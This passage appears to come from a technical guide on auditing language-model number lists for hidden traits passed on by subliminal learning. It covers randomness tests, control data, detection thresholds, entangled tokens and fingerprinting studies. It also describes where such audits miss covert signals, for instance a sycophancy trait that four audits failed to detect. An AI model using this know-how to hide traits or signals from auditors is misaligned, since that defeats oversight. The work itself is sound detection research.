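NIST's example of the serial test gives two different pairs of p-values for the ten bits 0011011101. The calculation ends with 0.9057 and 0.8805, but the interpretation just after it gives 0.8088 and 0.6703, which are the values the formula produces. *Testing the Tests* collects problems of this kind, including imprecise probability constants, wrong example calculations and bugs in the official program. NIST had already corrected the program's two template tests in 2014. *On pseudorandom number generators* concludes from a reproducible experiment that NIST's suite, as implemented, is inadequate for testing generators.

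In April 2022, NIST (2022) announced that it would revise the document. It plans to reject the suite's use for assessing cryptographic generators, improve the software and take up technical suggestions, such as supporting short sequences better and considering whether the tests are independent of each other. It had not started a draft at the time. The news page of NIST's *Random Bit Generation* project, last updated in December 2025, still lists no draft, so the 2010 text remains current.

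The cryptographic objection matters less for model-written numbers. A generator can pass every test and still be useless for making keys, because anyone who knows its seed can predict its output. But an auditor of number lists only wants to measure how far they depart from randomness, and the tests still work for that. The bugs do matter, so before testing the lists, the auditor can run the same program on many files from a good generator and check that about 1% fail each test at a threshold of 0.01.

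### How conversion to bits creates failures

Number lists are not bits, and the obvious way of converting them misleads. In ten binary digits, the numbers from 0 to 511 begin with 0 and the numbers from 512 to 999 begin with 1. The second group has only 488 members, so the leading bit of a perfectly random number in this range is 1 only 48.8% of the time. Among 100,000 such bits, there will be on average 48,800 ones and 51,200 zeros:

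*s* = 2,400 / √100,000 ≈ 7.6

The p-value is about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, even though the numbers were random. The software would also report a failed runs test, because *s* is above 4.

Keeping all ten bits is worse. Each of the first five is 1 in 48.8% of cases, each of the next two in 49.6%, and each of the last three in 50%. Over the full 1,000,000 bits, *s* comes to about 13.6. Giving the software the text file itself would be even worse. Computers usually store the digits 0 to 9 as eight-bit codes that all begin with 0011, so half of the bits in every digit never change.

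The auditor also has to decide what range the numbers should cover. If a model writes only three-digit numbers, spread evenly from 100 to 999, the leading bit is 1 in 54.2% of cases, so the bias is toward 1 instead of 0.

One remedy is to use a single bit that is fair whenever the numbers are, such as whether the number is odd or whether it is at least 500, but this throws away most of the information. Another is to discard all numbers above 511 and write the rest in nine bits, which wastes almost half the data. A third method keeps more of the information by splitting the range into blocks whose sizes are powers of two. Numbers from 0 to 511 give nine bits each, those from 512 to 767 give eight, those from 768 to 895 give seven, and so on. If the numbers are random, every bit is fair, and the method keeps an average of 8.12 bits per number.

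Simulation is more general because it also works for tests without a convenient formula. The auditor generates, say, 1,000 files of ideal random numbers with the same range, list lengths and format as the real file, converts them in the same way and computes the same statistic for each. If the real file's value is more extreme than nearly all the simulated values, the conversion cannot explain it.

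None of this will make ordinary model output pass. Suppose a model wrote odd numbers twice as often as even ones, as tuned models roughly do when asked for a number up to 100. In 100,000 numbers, the odd-or-even bit alone would give an *s* of about 105, whether or not the model had a trait.

### Joining thousands of short lists

A list of ten numbers supplies about 100 bits, the minimum for NIST's simplest tests. Joining 10,000 lists gives a stream long enough for every test in the suite, but about a tenth of its neighbouring pairs join the last number of one list to the first number of the next, which the model produced independently. If the model avoids repeats within a list, these pairs weaken that pattern in the joined stream.

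Joining the lists can also add patterns. If the first number in each answer tends to be larger than the rest, a pattern repeats every ten numbers, which the Fourier test can detect. If answers stay close to the starting numbers in the request, the stream alternates between stretches of low and high numbers and may fail the block and cumulative sums tests. These regularities are real, but they come from the layout of the task. The order in which the auditor joins the lists is also arbitrary, and changing it will change some p-values.

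Another problem with testing each list separately is that NIST's formulas are approximations for long sequences, from about a thousand bits upwards. With 100 fair bits, the monobit test fails when either symbol appears 63 or more times, which happens 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. NIST judges a set of sequences by the share that passes, which should be within three standard errors of 99%. For 10,000 sequences, this means at least 98.7%. Because of the higher failure rate, about one random dataset in five would miss that mark if its sequences were 100 bits long.

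It is better to keep the lists separate but pool their counts. For example, the auditor can count how often neighbouring numbers in the same list share a last digit, add up the counts over all lists, and compare the total with totals from simulated lists of the same lengths.

### FLIPS: the same statistics as a fingerprint

So far, the tests have only been used to classify numbers as random or not, and numbers from language models almost always fail. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, instead uses the tests to help regulators check whether a company is still running a model in the configuration they audited. A configuration consists of the model's weights, any compression of those weights, the system prompt and the temperature. The researchers guessed that each configuration deviates from randomness in its own way.

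The researchers asked models for 500 symbols "drawn uniformly at random" from a set of two, and showed 30 symbols as an example. The two symbols were either 0 and 1 or arbitrary tokens such as "car" and "sun", which the researchers then converted to 0 and 1. This avoids the conversion problem, because a fair choice between two symbols is already a fair bit. The model also wrote each sequence in a single answer, so the researchers did not need to join separate answers.

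They computed 57 statistics from each answer. Thirty-one came from the NIST suite, one was the answer's length, and 19 described how each bit depended on the bits before it, such as how often a 1 followed 0-1-1. The last six described the opening of the sequence, where the prompt's influence should be strongest. They then trained a classifier, a large set of decision trees, on about 300 answers from each configuration. It first picks the most likely model and then one of that model's configurations, adding up the evidence from all available answers.

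The benchmark had 237 configurations of 25 open models. Every model appeared at four temperatures without a system prompt, and with four different system prompts at a temperature of 1.0. The remaining configurations were compressed versions and versions with weights edited to stop them refusing requests. Given 32 answers from an unidentified configuration, the classifier named the right one 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Its accuracy was 60% with 8 answers and 83% with 64. LLMmap, an earlier method that the researchers retrained for this task, never got above 33%.

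The differences between configurations are informative. Recall here is the share of samples from a configuration that the classifier attributed to it.

| Configuration | Recall with 32 answers |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 71.5% |
| System prompt demanding harmful answers | 86.2% |
| System prompt about a Conservative user | 57.3% |
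| System prompt about a Liberal user | 55.0% |
| Weights edited to remove refusals | 75.4% |

Higher temperatures make configurations harder to recognise because they make each choice more random. The standard subliminal-learning lists come from models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the hardest of the four settings.

The two political prompts are the closest match to an instruction to love owls. They tell the model to answer in keeping with the identity of the person it is speaking with, and differ only in whether that person is Conservative or Liberal. Neither prompt has anything to do with coin tosses, yet the classifier recognised them more than half the time when choosing among at least eight configurations per model. A system prompt can therefore leave traces in random-looking output on an unrelated subject. The traces are faint, however. The classifier almost never mistook one model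 for another, and it mostly confused system prompts or compression levels within the same model.

Richardeau and colleagues looked for the source of these traces in the models' token probabilities. At each step, they checked whether the two symbols' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other, as they always would be for a fair coin. For most pairs of symbols, this was true in fewer than 25% of steps. The researchers conclude that an arbitrary internal plan, which varies between configurations, usually determines the next symbol, rather than random sampling. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement, because when one symbol is just over twice as probable as the other, sampling still picks the less likely one about a third of the time. But the measurement does show that the probabilities are usually lopsided, which leaves room for each configuration to produce its own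 patterns.

Sequences of 0s and 1s passed 74% of the NIST tests on average, compared with 46% for the other pairs, perhaps because training data contains so many strings of zeros and ones. Even though they passed more tests, the classifier identified their configurations about as well as it did for the other pairs, with a recall of 75.5% against 76.1%. Across the 237 configurations, there was practically no correlation between how random the sequences were and how easily the classifier recognised them.

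In the monobit test, a sequence of 10,000 bits with 5,150 ones and another with 4,850 ones both get a p-value of 0.0027 and fail, even though one model leans towards 1 and the other towards 0. FLIPS keeps the direction and size of each departure, so the classifier can use them. A battery's pass or fail results only show an auditor whether the numbers are random, but the statistics behind them can help to tell one known source from another.

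Missing test results need careful handling. Some NIST tests, including the runs test, return no value when a sequence is too unbalanced. In the first version of the paper, the program filled each gap with the average for that sequence's own configuration before separating the training data from the test data, so the filled values acted as hidden labels. Only 2% to 3% of the values were missing, but about three quarters of the samples contained at least one gap. With 8 answers, accuracy was 96.2% with the leak and 24.6% without it, and the researchers had to redesign the method to reach the present 60%. An auditor who compares suspect lists with control data could make the same mistake by filling gaps separately for each group.

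Using FLIPS is also very different from auditing a finished file, because the tester chooses the question and needs hundreds of answers from every configuration the method is supposed to recognise. Richardeau and colleagues did not try it on number lists or on preferences for animals.

The classifier did worst on configurations missing from its training data. The researchers held out 10% of the configurations and added a detector to flag them as unknown. The detector caught 41% of the samples from these configurations, but only 23% of the samples it flagged came from them, which is 2.4 times better than flagging at random. In 91% of cases, the classifier's top prediction for a held-out configuration was a known one that differed from it in a single respect, such as the system prompt. Detection improved considerably when the researchers removed these similar configurations from the known set.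 An auditor who suspects an unknown trait can't count on that improvement, because a teacher with a system prompt about owls differs from the reference model only in its system prompt.

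## Choosing control data and setting a noise floor

For an auditor looking for a trait, numbers from the reference model the teacher came from are a better comparison than ideal random numbers, because a teacher told to love owls shares nearly all its number patterns with that model. Control data remove those shared patterns fully only if the two sources differ in nothing except the trait.

### What the control must share with the teacher

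When choosing control data, matching the base model matters most. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in a single answer, about as many new numbers as 30 of the standard lists contain. They trained a classifier on about 3,500 of these answers. It identified the source model 92.7% of the time from one new answer and 97.1% of the time from four. Linear discriminant analysis, a much older and simpler method, reached 91.3% using summaries such as digit counts and the changes between neighbouring numbers. An auditor who compares lists from Qwen with control data from Llama will therefore find a large difference caused by the base models, whether or not the Qwen model has a hidden preference for owls.

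Control data from a commercial service may not match the model being tested, even if the model names are the same. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared text from 31 services offering Llama models with text from the weights Meta released, and found that 11 services produced a different distribution. Providers may compress a model's weights, fine-tune the model or add a watermark without telling users.

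In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) measured how large such differences are by asking 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or city, in four languages. He compared the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
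| The same model from two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The distance between two halves of one model's answers is mostly sampling error. An auditor who gets control data from a different provider should expect a distance closer to 0.227, even without a trait. In 10 of the 34 provider pairs, the two providers' versions of the same model were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models.

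Compressing a model's weights has less effect when the compression is mild. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests on text from compressed models, and none reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B. Richardeau and colleagues recognised 4-bit versions from their coin tosses 86.6% of the time and 8-bit versions 60.7% of the time. An 8-bit version is therefore a better control than a 4-bit one for an auditor who can't run the full model.

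The control should also answer the same requests as the teacher, because the starting numbers in a request influence the numbers the model writes next. Hadley and Gultepe made their control data this way, using the original model with no system prompt. But they saw that a model's lists differ slightly between having no system prompt, one about owls and one about lions. Comparing the teacher with a control that has no system prompt therefore mixes the effect of the owls with the effect of having any instruction. Kim and Choi instead told their control, "You are a helpful assistant."

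A small mismatch in temperature could look like a weak trait. When Kim and Choi raised the temperature of a neutral Qwen model, its numbers moved partly in the same direction as the trait teachers' numbers, though at most a third as far.

A filter can remove more answers from one dataset than from the other. Kim and Choi's neutral model continued rising sequences past 999, as in 654, 825, 996, 1167, 1338, more often than the trait teachers did (9.6% against 6.5% to 7.7%). This was why it wrote more numbers beginning with 1. A filter that rejects numbers above 999 would discard more of the neutral model's answers and hide part of this difference. The auditor should apply the same filter to both datasets and compare the share of answers that pass in each.

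If the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning, the control needs to be fine-tuned too. Kim and Choi trained each of these teachers on 200 question-and-answer pairs about a favourite animal, mixed with 400 of the base model's own ordinary answers. For the control, they replaced the 200 pairs with additional ordinary answers and kept the rest of the training the same.

Even a well-matched control doesn't provide a noise floor by itself. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared their classifier's AUC of 0.53 on panda and control lists with the 0.50 expected from guessing. A better baseline would be the same classifier's AUC when telling apart two sets of trait-free lists, such as lists written under two neutral system prompts. If that were also 0.53, the panda result would not be evidence of a trait.

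### Kim and Choi's detection procedure

Kim and Choi set their noise floor by comparing many trait-free models. They tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with 16 traits (eight rare animals and eight emotions) in six formats that contain no words. In the number format, each request gave three three-digit numbers and asked for eight more. For each trait and format, they followed these steps:

1. They prepared two separate sets of 6,144 requests. The trait teacher and the control answered every request twice, which gave 12,288 answers per model in each half of the data.
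2. They counted features in the new numbers. A feature is a character at a given position, such as an 8 as the second digit. Its rate is the share of numbers with that character there, among all numbers long enough to have that position.
3. In the first half, they subtracted the control's rate from the teacher's for every feature and kept the three largest increases.
4. In the second half, they measured those three differences again and estimated the sampling error with a bootstrap. They drew 6,144 requests at random from that half, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference, and did this 200 times. The spread of the results shows how much the difference varies by chance, and *z* is the difference divided by that spread.
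5. They counted a feature as over-represented if *z* was at least 3 and the difference was at least τ, a threshold that they set separately for each model and format.

For prompted teachers, τ came from ten neutral system prompts:

τ = 2 × median of the largest feature differences between neutral prompts

On Qwen's numbers, τ was 0.50 percentage points. Suppose a slug-loving teacher writes 8 as the second digit in 11.0% of its numbers and the control does so in 10.2%. The 0.8-point difference is above τ, but a 0.4-point difference would fail, however small its sampling error.

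The second half of the data is needed because the largest of many differences is often large partly by chance, and measuring it again on new requests corrects for this. The bootstrap draws whole requests because the numbers within an answer depend on each other and on the starting numbers. It also uses the same requests for both models, so an unusual set of starting numbers affects both.

The *z* requirement can't replace τ, because more data makes *z* larger for the same difference but doesn't change τ. Each half contains about 98,000 new numbers per model. If these were independent, a rise from 10% to 10.4% would give a *z* of about 3, and with more data even smaller differences would pass. Neutral prompts do differ slightly, which explains the 8 to 40 features mentioned earlier.

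The procedure uses 24,576 answers per model, more than twice the 10,000 in the standard subliminal-learning dataset. An auditor with only the standard dataset would get larger sampling errors.

### What the procedure detected

Kim and Choi found an over-represented feature in 84 of 96 combinations of trait and format for prompted Qwen teachers, and in 47 of 96 for prompted Llama teachers.

| Format | Qwen traits detected, of 16 | τ for Qwen, in percentage points | τ for Llama, in percentage points |
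|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers | 15 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| Punctuation marks | 16 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Mathematical operators | 8 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Hexadecimal digits | 16 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| DNA-like letters | 16 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| One-line code | 13 | 5.83 | 5.81 |

To check for false alarms, they ran the procedure 24 times on neutral system prompts that they had not used to set τ. No feature passed in any run, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%.

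When applied to numbers, the procedure detected every Qwen trait except calmness, but none of the eight emotions in Llama. The threshold was almost three times as high for Llama's numbers as for Qwen's, because changing the neutral prompt affects Llama's numbers more. Llama also writes whole numbers as single tokens, which spreads a trait's influence over many separate numbers, while Qwen writes digit by digit, which makes a shift in a single digit more likely.

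Because the procedure tests only the largest single difference, it can miss a trait that changes many features slightly. For the rare animals, Qwen's total shift from the control was twice as large with operators as with numbers, yet only one of the eight animals passed. The shift was spread over 395 features, and the largest shift in any single feature was only about the size of τ.

The factor of 2 in τ is a choice, so Kim and Choi also tried other thresholds. The next table gives the share of runs in which the largest difference exceeded each threshold, without the *z* requirement.

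| Threshold | Prompted teachers with a trait | Neutral prompts | Fine-tuned teachers with a trait | Fine-tuned teachers without a trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 τ | 99% | 54% | 69% | 54% |
| 0.75 τ | 91% | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| τ | 70% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 τ | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

τ is twice the median for neutral prompts, so about half of the new neutral runs should exceed half of τ, and 54% did. Lowering the threshold from τ to three quarters of τ raises the share of trait teachers above it from 70% to 91%, but produces one false alarm in 24 runs. Kim and Choi's choice of τ was therefore cautious for prompted teachers.

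### Why fine-tuned teachers went undetected

None of the fine-tuned teachers had an over-represented feature in any of 144 combinations. For numbers, this result covers only the eight animals in each model, because Kim and Choi tested fine-tuned emotions only in three of the other formats.

The thresholds were much higher here, at 4.16 percentage points for Qwen's numbers and 5.65 for Llama's. Kim and Choi set them by comparing eight fine-tuned teachers without a trait, and separately trained models differ from each other more than one model does under different neutral prompts. The high thresholds do not explain the result, because fine-tuned teachers with and without a trait exceeded every threshold at similar rates, as shown in the table. A lower threshold would mainly have added false alarms.

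Kim and Choi attribute this to a difference in how the two kinds of teacher represent the trait. A prompted teacher can attend to its instruction at every step, and the meaning of the trait influences many of its choices. For example, teachers told to love large or fast animals tended to write larger numbers. Fine-tuning instead made the model favour the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "ch" for chub, almost everywhere. That fragment doesn't belong in a list of digits, so the digits hardly changed.

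The fine-tuned teachers still had their traits. When Kim and Choi prevented them from writing digits, the name of each of the 16 traits appeared more often than in the controls, in both Qwen and Llama. This check requires access to the teacher, so it can't be run with only a finished file.

Their fine-tuning was also short and narrow, with only one pass through 600 examples. Other kinds of fine-tuning might change the digits more. Cloud and colleagues transmitted preferences through number lists from both fine-tuned and prompted teachers, so such lists can carry a signal that doesn't show up in counts of single characters.

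### From a difference to a particular trait

A feature above τ in a raven teacher's numbers may not be specific to ravens. Kim and Choi compared the traits and found that 81% of the reproducible shift on Qwen's numbers was common to all of them. Telling the model to love something, hate it or just think about it had similar effects on its internal state. With any such target in the prompt, the model followed the pattern of the starting numbers less closely, and the share of continuations that rose or fell steadily dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points.

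Teachers with other traits can control for this shared effect, but a neutral assistant prompt cannot. Kim and Choi took each rare-animal teacher's difference from the neutral model and subtracted the average difference for the other seven. In ordinary number lists, only two of the eight teachers then had any feature above τ. Most of what the main procedure detected was therefore evidence that the prompt contained some target, not evidence of which animal it was.

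They then banned some of these features while the teachers wrote. Each ban applied to every teacher, so differences in the bans could not explain differences in the output. For numbers, features specific to one trait now passed τ in 17 of 32 combinations of teacher and ban.

The full pattern of differences was more informative than any single feature. Kim and Choi correlated each teacher's pattern in the first half of the data with all eight teachers' patterns in the second half. Across six bans, four on numbers and two on hexadecimal digits, the best match was the same teacher's pattern in 45 of 48 cases, compared with six expected from guessing. For the four number bans alone, the same teacher matched best in 30 of 32 cases.

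So the outputs contain information about which trait a teacher has, even when no single digit reveals it. But the test involved choosing among eight known teachers, with thousands of reference answers from each. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a file more closely resembles the output of a raven teacher or a snail teacher, but if the real trait were not among the candidates, the method would still return the closest one.

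The match also depends more on the animal than on the teacher's attitude to it. Patterns from teachers told to love an animal had correlations of 0.46 to 0.78 with patterns from teachers told to think often about the same animal. When the animals were different, the correlations were slightly below zero. A system prompt that only mentions ravens a lot could therefore be mistaken for one that makes the teacher love them.

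### When there is no teacher to query

An auditor often has only a file of lists of numbers and perhaps a note of which model wrote them. The auditor can use several substitutes for a matched control, but each leaves something uncontrolled.

| Substitute control | What remains confounded |
|---|---|
| New lists from the public weights of the same model | Unknown system prompt, temperature, filter and compression |
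| New lists from the most similar model available | Everything that distinguishes the two models |
| Other datasets from the same supplier | Different requests or settings; a trait present in all the datasets cancels out |
| One part of the file against another | A trait present throughout the file cancels out |

New lists from the right model are usually the best control data, provided the file includes the requests. If the settings are unknown, the auditor can generate lists under many plausible settings and use them all to set the threshold. Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies did this in *API-TAIL* (2026) to catch providers who secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. They generated text under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties, compression levels and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the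 threshold that honest audits would exceed 5% of the time, then used the highest one. This keeps false alarms at or below about 5% if the true configuration is among those tested.

Setting thresholds this way lowers a test's power. Two existing two-sample tests with such thresholds never detected a provider that replaced 10% of 200 responses. The researchers' own test detected the main substitute in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the type of request. It first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch of responses, which a different temperature or default system prompt can cause, and then looks for individual responses that still seem unusual. This method would work poorly for number lists, because a trait from a system prompt is itself a small shift across the whole batch. An auditor can still set the threshold the same way, but will miss any trait weaker than the effect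 of an unknown temperature or neutral prompt.

If the base model is unknown, a classifier like the one Meng and colleagues used might narrow the possibilities. The auditor would have to train it on lists in the same format as the file. Its output would always be one of the models in its training data, even if none of them wrote the file.

An auditor can also train a student on the suspect lists and examine it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes a tool that needs only the student and its base model. The tool searches for tokens that have become unusually probable in the student, and it uses placebo students trained on clean data to set its false-alarm rate. These placebo students serve the same purpose as Kim and Choi's neutral prompts. Training them requires clean lists in a matching format, so the auditor still has to find suitable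 control data.

The tool is designed for traits tied to a particular word, such as an animal or company name. Madl also tested sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Students acquired it at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families.

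## Comparing how often each number appears

Once an auditor has suitable control data, the simplest comparison is to count how often each number occurs in the suspect and control files. This ignores the order of the numbers and the request that produced each list. Whether frequencies are enough to detect a trait depends on where the trait's signal appears, which seems to differ between models.

### Two tests for two sets of counts

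The chi-square test, described earlier for comparing a model's numbers with a known target, can also compare two files. Suppose each file contains 10,000 numbers and the auditor sorts them into three ranges.

| Range | Suspect file | Control file | Expected in each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 299 | 2,900 | 3,000 | 2,950 |
| 300 to 699 | 4,000 | 4,050 | 4,025 |
| 700 to 999 | 3,100 | 2,950 | 3,025 |

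The null hypothesis is that both files come from the same distribution. Pooling the files gives the best estimate of that distribution, and because they are the same size, each number's expected count in either file is the average of its two observed counts. The formula given earlier yields a χ² of 5.72 for the six counts.

The G test uses logarithms instead of squares:

G = 2 × sum of [observed × ln(observed / expected)] = 5.72

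If the null hypothesis is true, both results approximately follow a chi-square distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of categories minus one when there are two files. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two tests nearly always agree when counts are large. With small counts they disagree more often and neither is reliable, so a common rule is to require an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. With 100,000 numbers per file, each number from 0 to 999 occurs 100 times on average, but an auditor may still have to merge the cells for numbers that the model rarely writes.

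Both tests also assume that the numbers are independent, but numbers in the same list are not. One solution is to count only the first number of each list. Another is a permutation test, in which the auditor repeatedly assigns whole lists to the two files at random, recalculates χ², and checks how often it is at least as large as the original value. If both models answered the same requests, the auditor instead swaps the two models' answers to randomly chosen requests.

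### Significance is not size

Total variation distance measures how different two files are, which a p-value does not. In the table, the shares in the three ranges differ by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The distance is half the sum of these differences, which is 1.5 points, or 0.015.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to measure the gap between a teacher and a student, can also compare two files. For the shares in the table, with the suspect file in the teacher's place, it is 0.00057. This is the average evidence that one number from the suspect file gives about its source. Over 10,000 numbers, the evidence adds up to about 5.7, or odds of roughly 300 to 1, for someone who knows both distributions exactly. Swapping the files changes the divergence, and the divergence is infinite if the suspect file contains a number that the control file lacks. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids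 both problems by comparing each file with the average of the two.

Now suppose both files were ten times as large, with the same shares. χ² would rise to 57 and the p-value would fall to about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, but both measures of size would stay the same. For two files of equal size, the relationship is exact:

G = 2 × (numbers in both files) × (Jensen–Shannon divergence)

Any real difference, however small, therefore becomes significant with enough data. This includes the differences between neutral system prompts, so Kim and Choi required a minimum difference as well as a high *z*.

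Distances measured from samples also come out too large. If two files each contain 100,000 numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999, the true distance is zero, but the measured total variation distance would be about 0.056, because the counts differ by chance and the absolute differences add up. Even in the three-range table, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.008, half of what the auditor measured. The auditor should therefore set the noise floor with trait-free files of the same size.

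### Entangled tokens

A test on all 1,000 numbers includes many that a trait barely affects. An auditor could detect the trait more easily if they knew in advance which numbers to count. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) proposes a way to find these numbers.

They told a model that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. The most likely answer was "owl". They then picked out the most likely number tokens, such as 087, though all the number tokens had small probabilities. They call such a number entangled with "owl", meaning that when the probability of one rises, so does the probability of the other.

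A language model compares its final internal state with a stored vector for each token. The closer the match, the higher the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. Because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the internal state has only a few thousand dimensions, the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so a state that raises the logit of "owl" will slightly raise the logits of some unrelated tokens too. Zur and colleagues suggest that an owl-loving teacher therefore writes 087 more often, and that a student trained to write 087 more often becomes more likely to say "owl".

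The link also worked in reverse. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 087 made "owl" one of its five most likely answers, up from a probability of 1%. Telling it to love 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for 7 of 18 in the original study.

They then checked the number lists that Qwen teachers had written for the original study. For each animal, they calculated

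frequency ratio = rate of its entangled numbers in its own dataset / their rate in the other animals' datasets

For most animals the ratio was above 1. They also compared every animal's entangled numbers with every dataset and showed the ratios as a heat map. The high values tended to lie on the diagonal, where an animal's numbers are compared with its own dataset, so the frequencies could often show which animal a teacher loved. They give no success rate, so it is hard to say how often an auditor would be right.

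Datasets generated for other animals are a good control here because they cancel the shift that Kim and Choi found in all their trait teachers. But an auditor with only one suspect file would first have to generate them.

The method failed for some animals, including the elephant. According to Zur and colleagues, preferences for these animals tended to transfer poorly, perhaps because no number is strongly entangled with them. The preference for elephants also failed to transfer in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues. The datasets the method misses are not necessarily harmless, however, because Hu and colleagues showed that lists that produce no transfer can still carry a signal.

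### How strong the entanglement is

Ratios can exaggerate differences between small counts. If a number appears 10 times in one file and 5 times in another of the same size, the ratio is 2, but the p-value is about 0.20. If it appears 600 times in one and 500 times in the other, the ratio is only 1.2, but the p-value is about 0.003. An auditor who ranks numbers by their ratios will mostly find rare numbers whose counts differ by chance.

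Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, repeated the reverse test on 56 animals in Llama-3.2-1B and found a related problem. They divided each animal's probability after "you love [number]" by its probability with an empty prompt, and kept the number that gave the highest ratio. The ratio was above 1 for 52 animals and above 10 for 35. But animals with a low starting probability had much higher ratios, partly because the starting probability is the denominator. For example, a prompt that gave every animal a probability of 0.01% would produce a hundredfold increase for an animal that started at 0.0001% and no increase for one that started at 0.01%. When they subtracted the probabilities instead, 41 of the 56 animals still showed an increase, and the starting probability hardly mattered.

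Keeping the best of several numbers also favours high ratios. This selection can't fully explain the results, because the same procedure gave a ratio above 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned model and only 1 of 20 in its base model. The two models' token vectors were nearly identical, so their geometry alone does not produce the effect. The base model may not treat "you love 087" as an instruction. Whatever the reason for the difference, an auditor should look for entangled numbers in the tuned model that wrote the file.

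Zur and colleagues' method of selecting numbers has another weakness. *Was it owl a dream*, a forum post describing one night's work, examined their published logit changes for ten animals and found that the logits of all the number tokens tended to move together. For the peacock, the logits of the most affected numbers rose by about 9, while for the octopus even the highest change was −0.06. The supposedly entangled numbers looked like the upper end of an ordinary spread around each animal's average.

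A shift common to all numbers doesn't affect which number a model writes. For example, adding 9 to every number's logit leaves their probabilities relative to each other unchanged. An auditor should therefore subtract the average change before choosing which numbers to count.

Readers of the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that it did not test whether the stored vectors for "owl" and 087 were similar. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, later measured such similarities for 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The similarity between an animal's vector and a number's vector had an average correlation with how strongly the number promoted the animal of 0.188 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.108 in the 70B version. Similarity therefore predicts the effect only weakly, explaining about 4% of the variation in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one.

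Qwen models split numbers into single digits, which complicates the measurement. When Velmurugan scored complete three-digit numbers in two small Qwen3 models, the correlation between the animal-to-number and number-to-animal effects was about −0.05 in both. Averaging the score over a number's digits and pooling numbers of different lengths gave correlations of up to 0.23, but these came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Zur and colleagues explain their results by a single entangled token, but they report them for Qwen2.5-7B, which splits 087 into three tokens, so the explanation does not fit that model neatly. Anyone using their method on a Qwen file should score whole numbers and compare only numbers of the same length.

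### Transfer without entangled tokens

Even where entanglement exists, transfer may not depend on it. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) replied to Zur and colleagues with evidence that a preference can pass through number lists without entangled tokens. They also found that transfer does not require the teacher to sample at random, even though random sampling is how unlikely numbers get into the lists. They attribute most of the signal to a small share of tokens, called divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

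Zur and colleagues tested whether unlikely numbers are necessary by having an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano write lists using only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers. The success rate fell from 60% to about 28%, so the excluded numbers were not essential. The drop does not prove that they carried the signal, because excluding them also changes the sequences around them.

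Nief and colleagues made some teachers always choose the most likely token. The liking for cats transferred best this way, while the liking for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. Unlikely numbers therefore can't be necessary for the liking for cats to transfer, but they may help the liking for eagles transfer. The nature of the trait matters too. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions, found that entanglement in Qwen2.5-7B predicted which of these preferences transferred most strongly.

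Entangled numbers can therefore be useful when they are over-represented, but their absence does not clear a file.

### Keeping only the frequencies

A more direct way to find out whether frequencies carry a trait is to remove everything else from the lists and train a student on what remains. Tang and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M, a small open model that has had no instruction tuning, and two variants of it. The procedure had four steps:

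1. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer one animal and had it write 10,000 answers.
2. They counted how often each number came first in an answer.
3. They took answers from the untuned base model, and kept the requests, the format and the length of each list.
4. They replaced every number in those answers with an independent draw from the teacher's first-number frequencies.

The new numbers do not depend on the request or on each other, so only the frequencies can carry the trait. The researchers then measured how much of the original transfer survived:

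share retained = (resampled − control) / (original − control)

Each term is the probability that a student gives to the teacher's animal. For dogs in Pythia-160M, this was 73.0% after training on the teacher's own lists, 45.9% after the resampled lists, and 1.1% after the base model's lists, so 62% of the transfer remained after resampling.

| Trait | Pythia-160M | Variant with a different order of training data | Variant that also had different starting weights |
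|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 62% | 92% | 46% |
| Cat | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Lion | 52% | 40% | 72% |
| Pig | 69% | 91% | 47% |

Transfer also depended on which numbers were common. In a further control, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers of the same length, so that 43 might get the frequency of 71. The distribution stayed just as uneven, but transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. This is good evidence that a frequency test can measure something that affects transfer, at least in Pythia.

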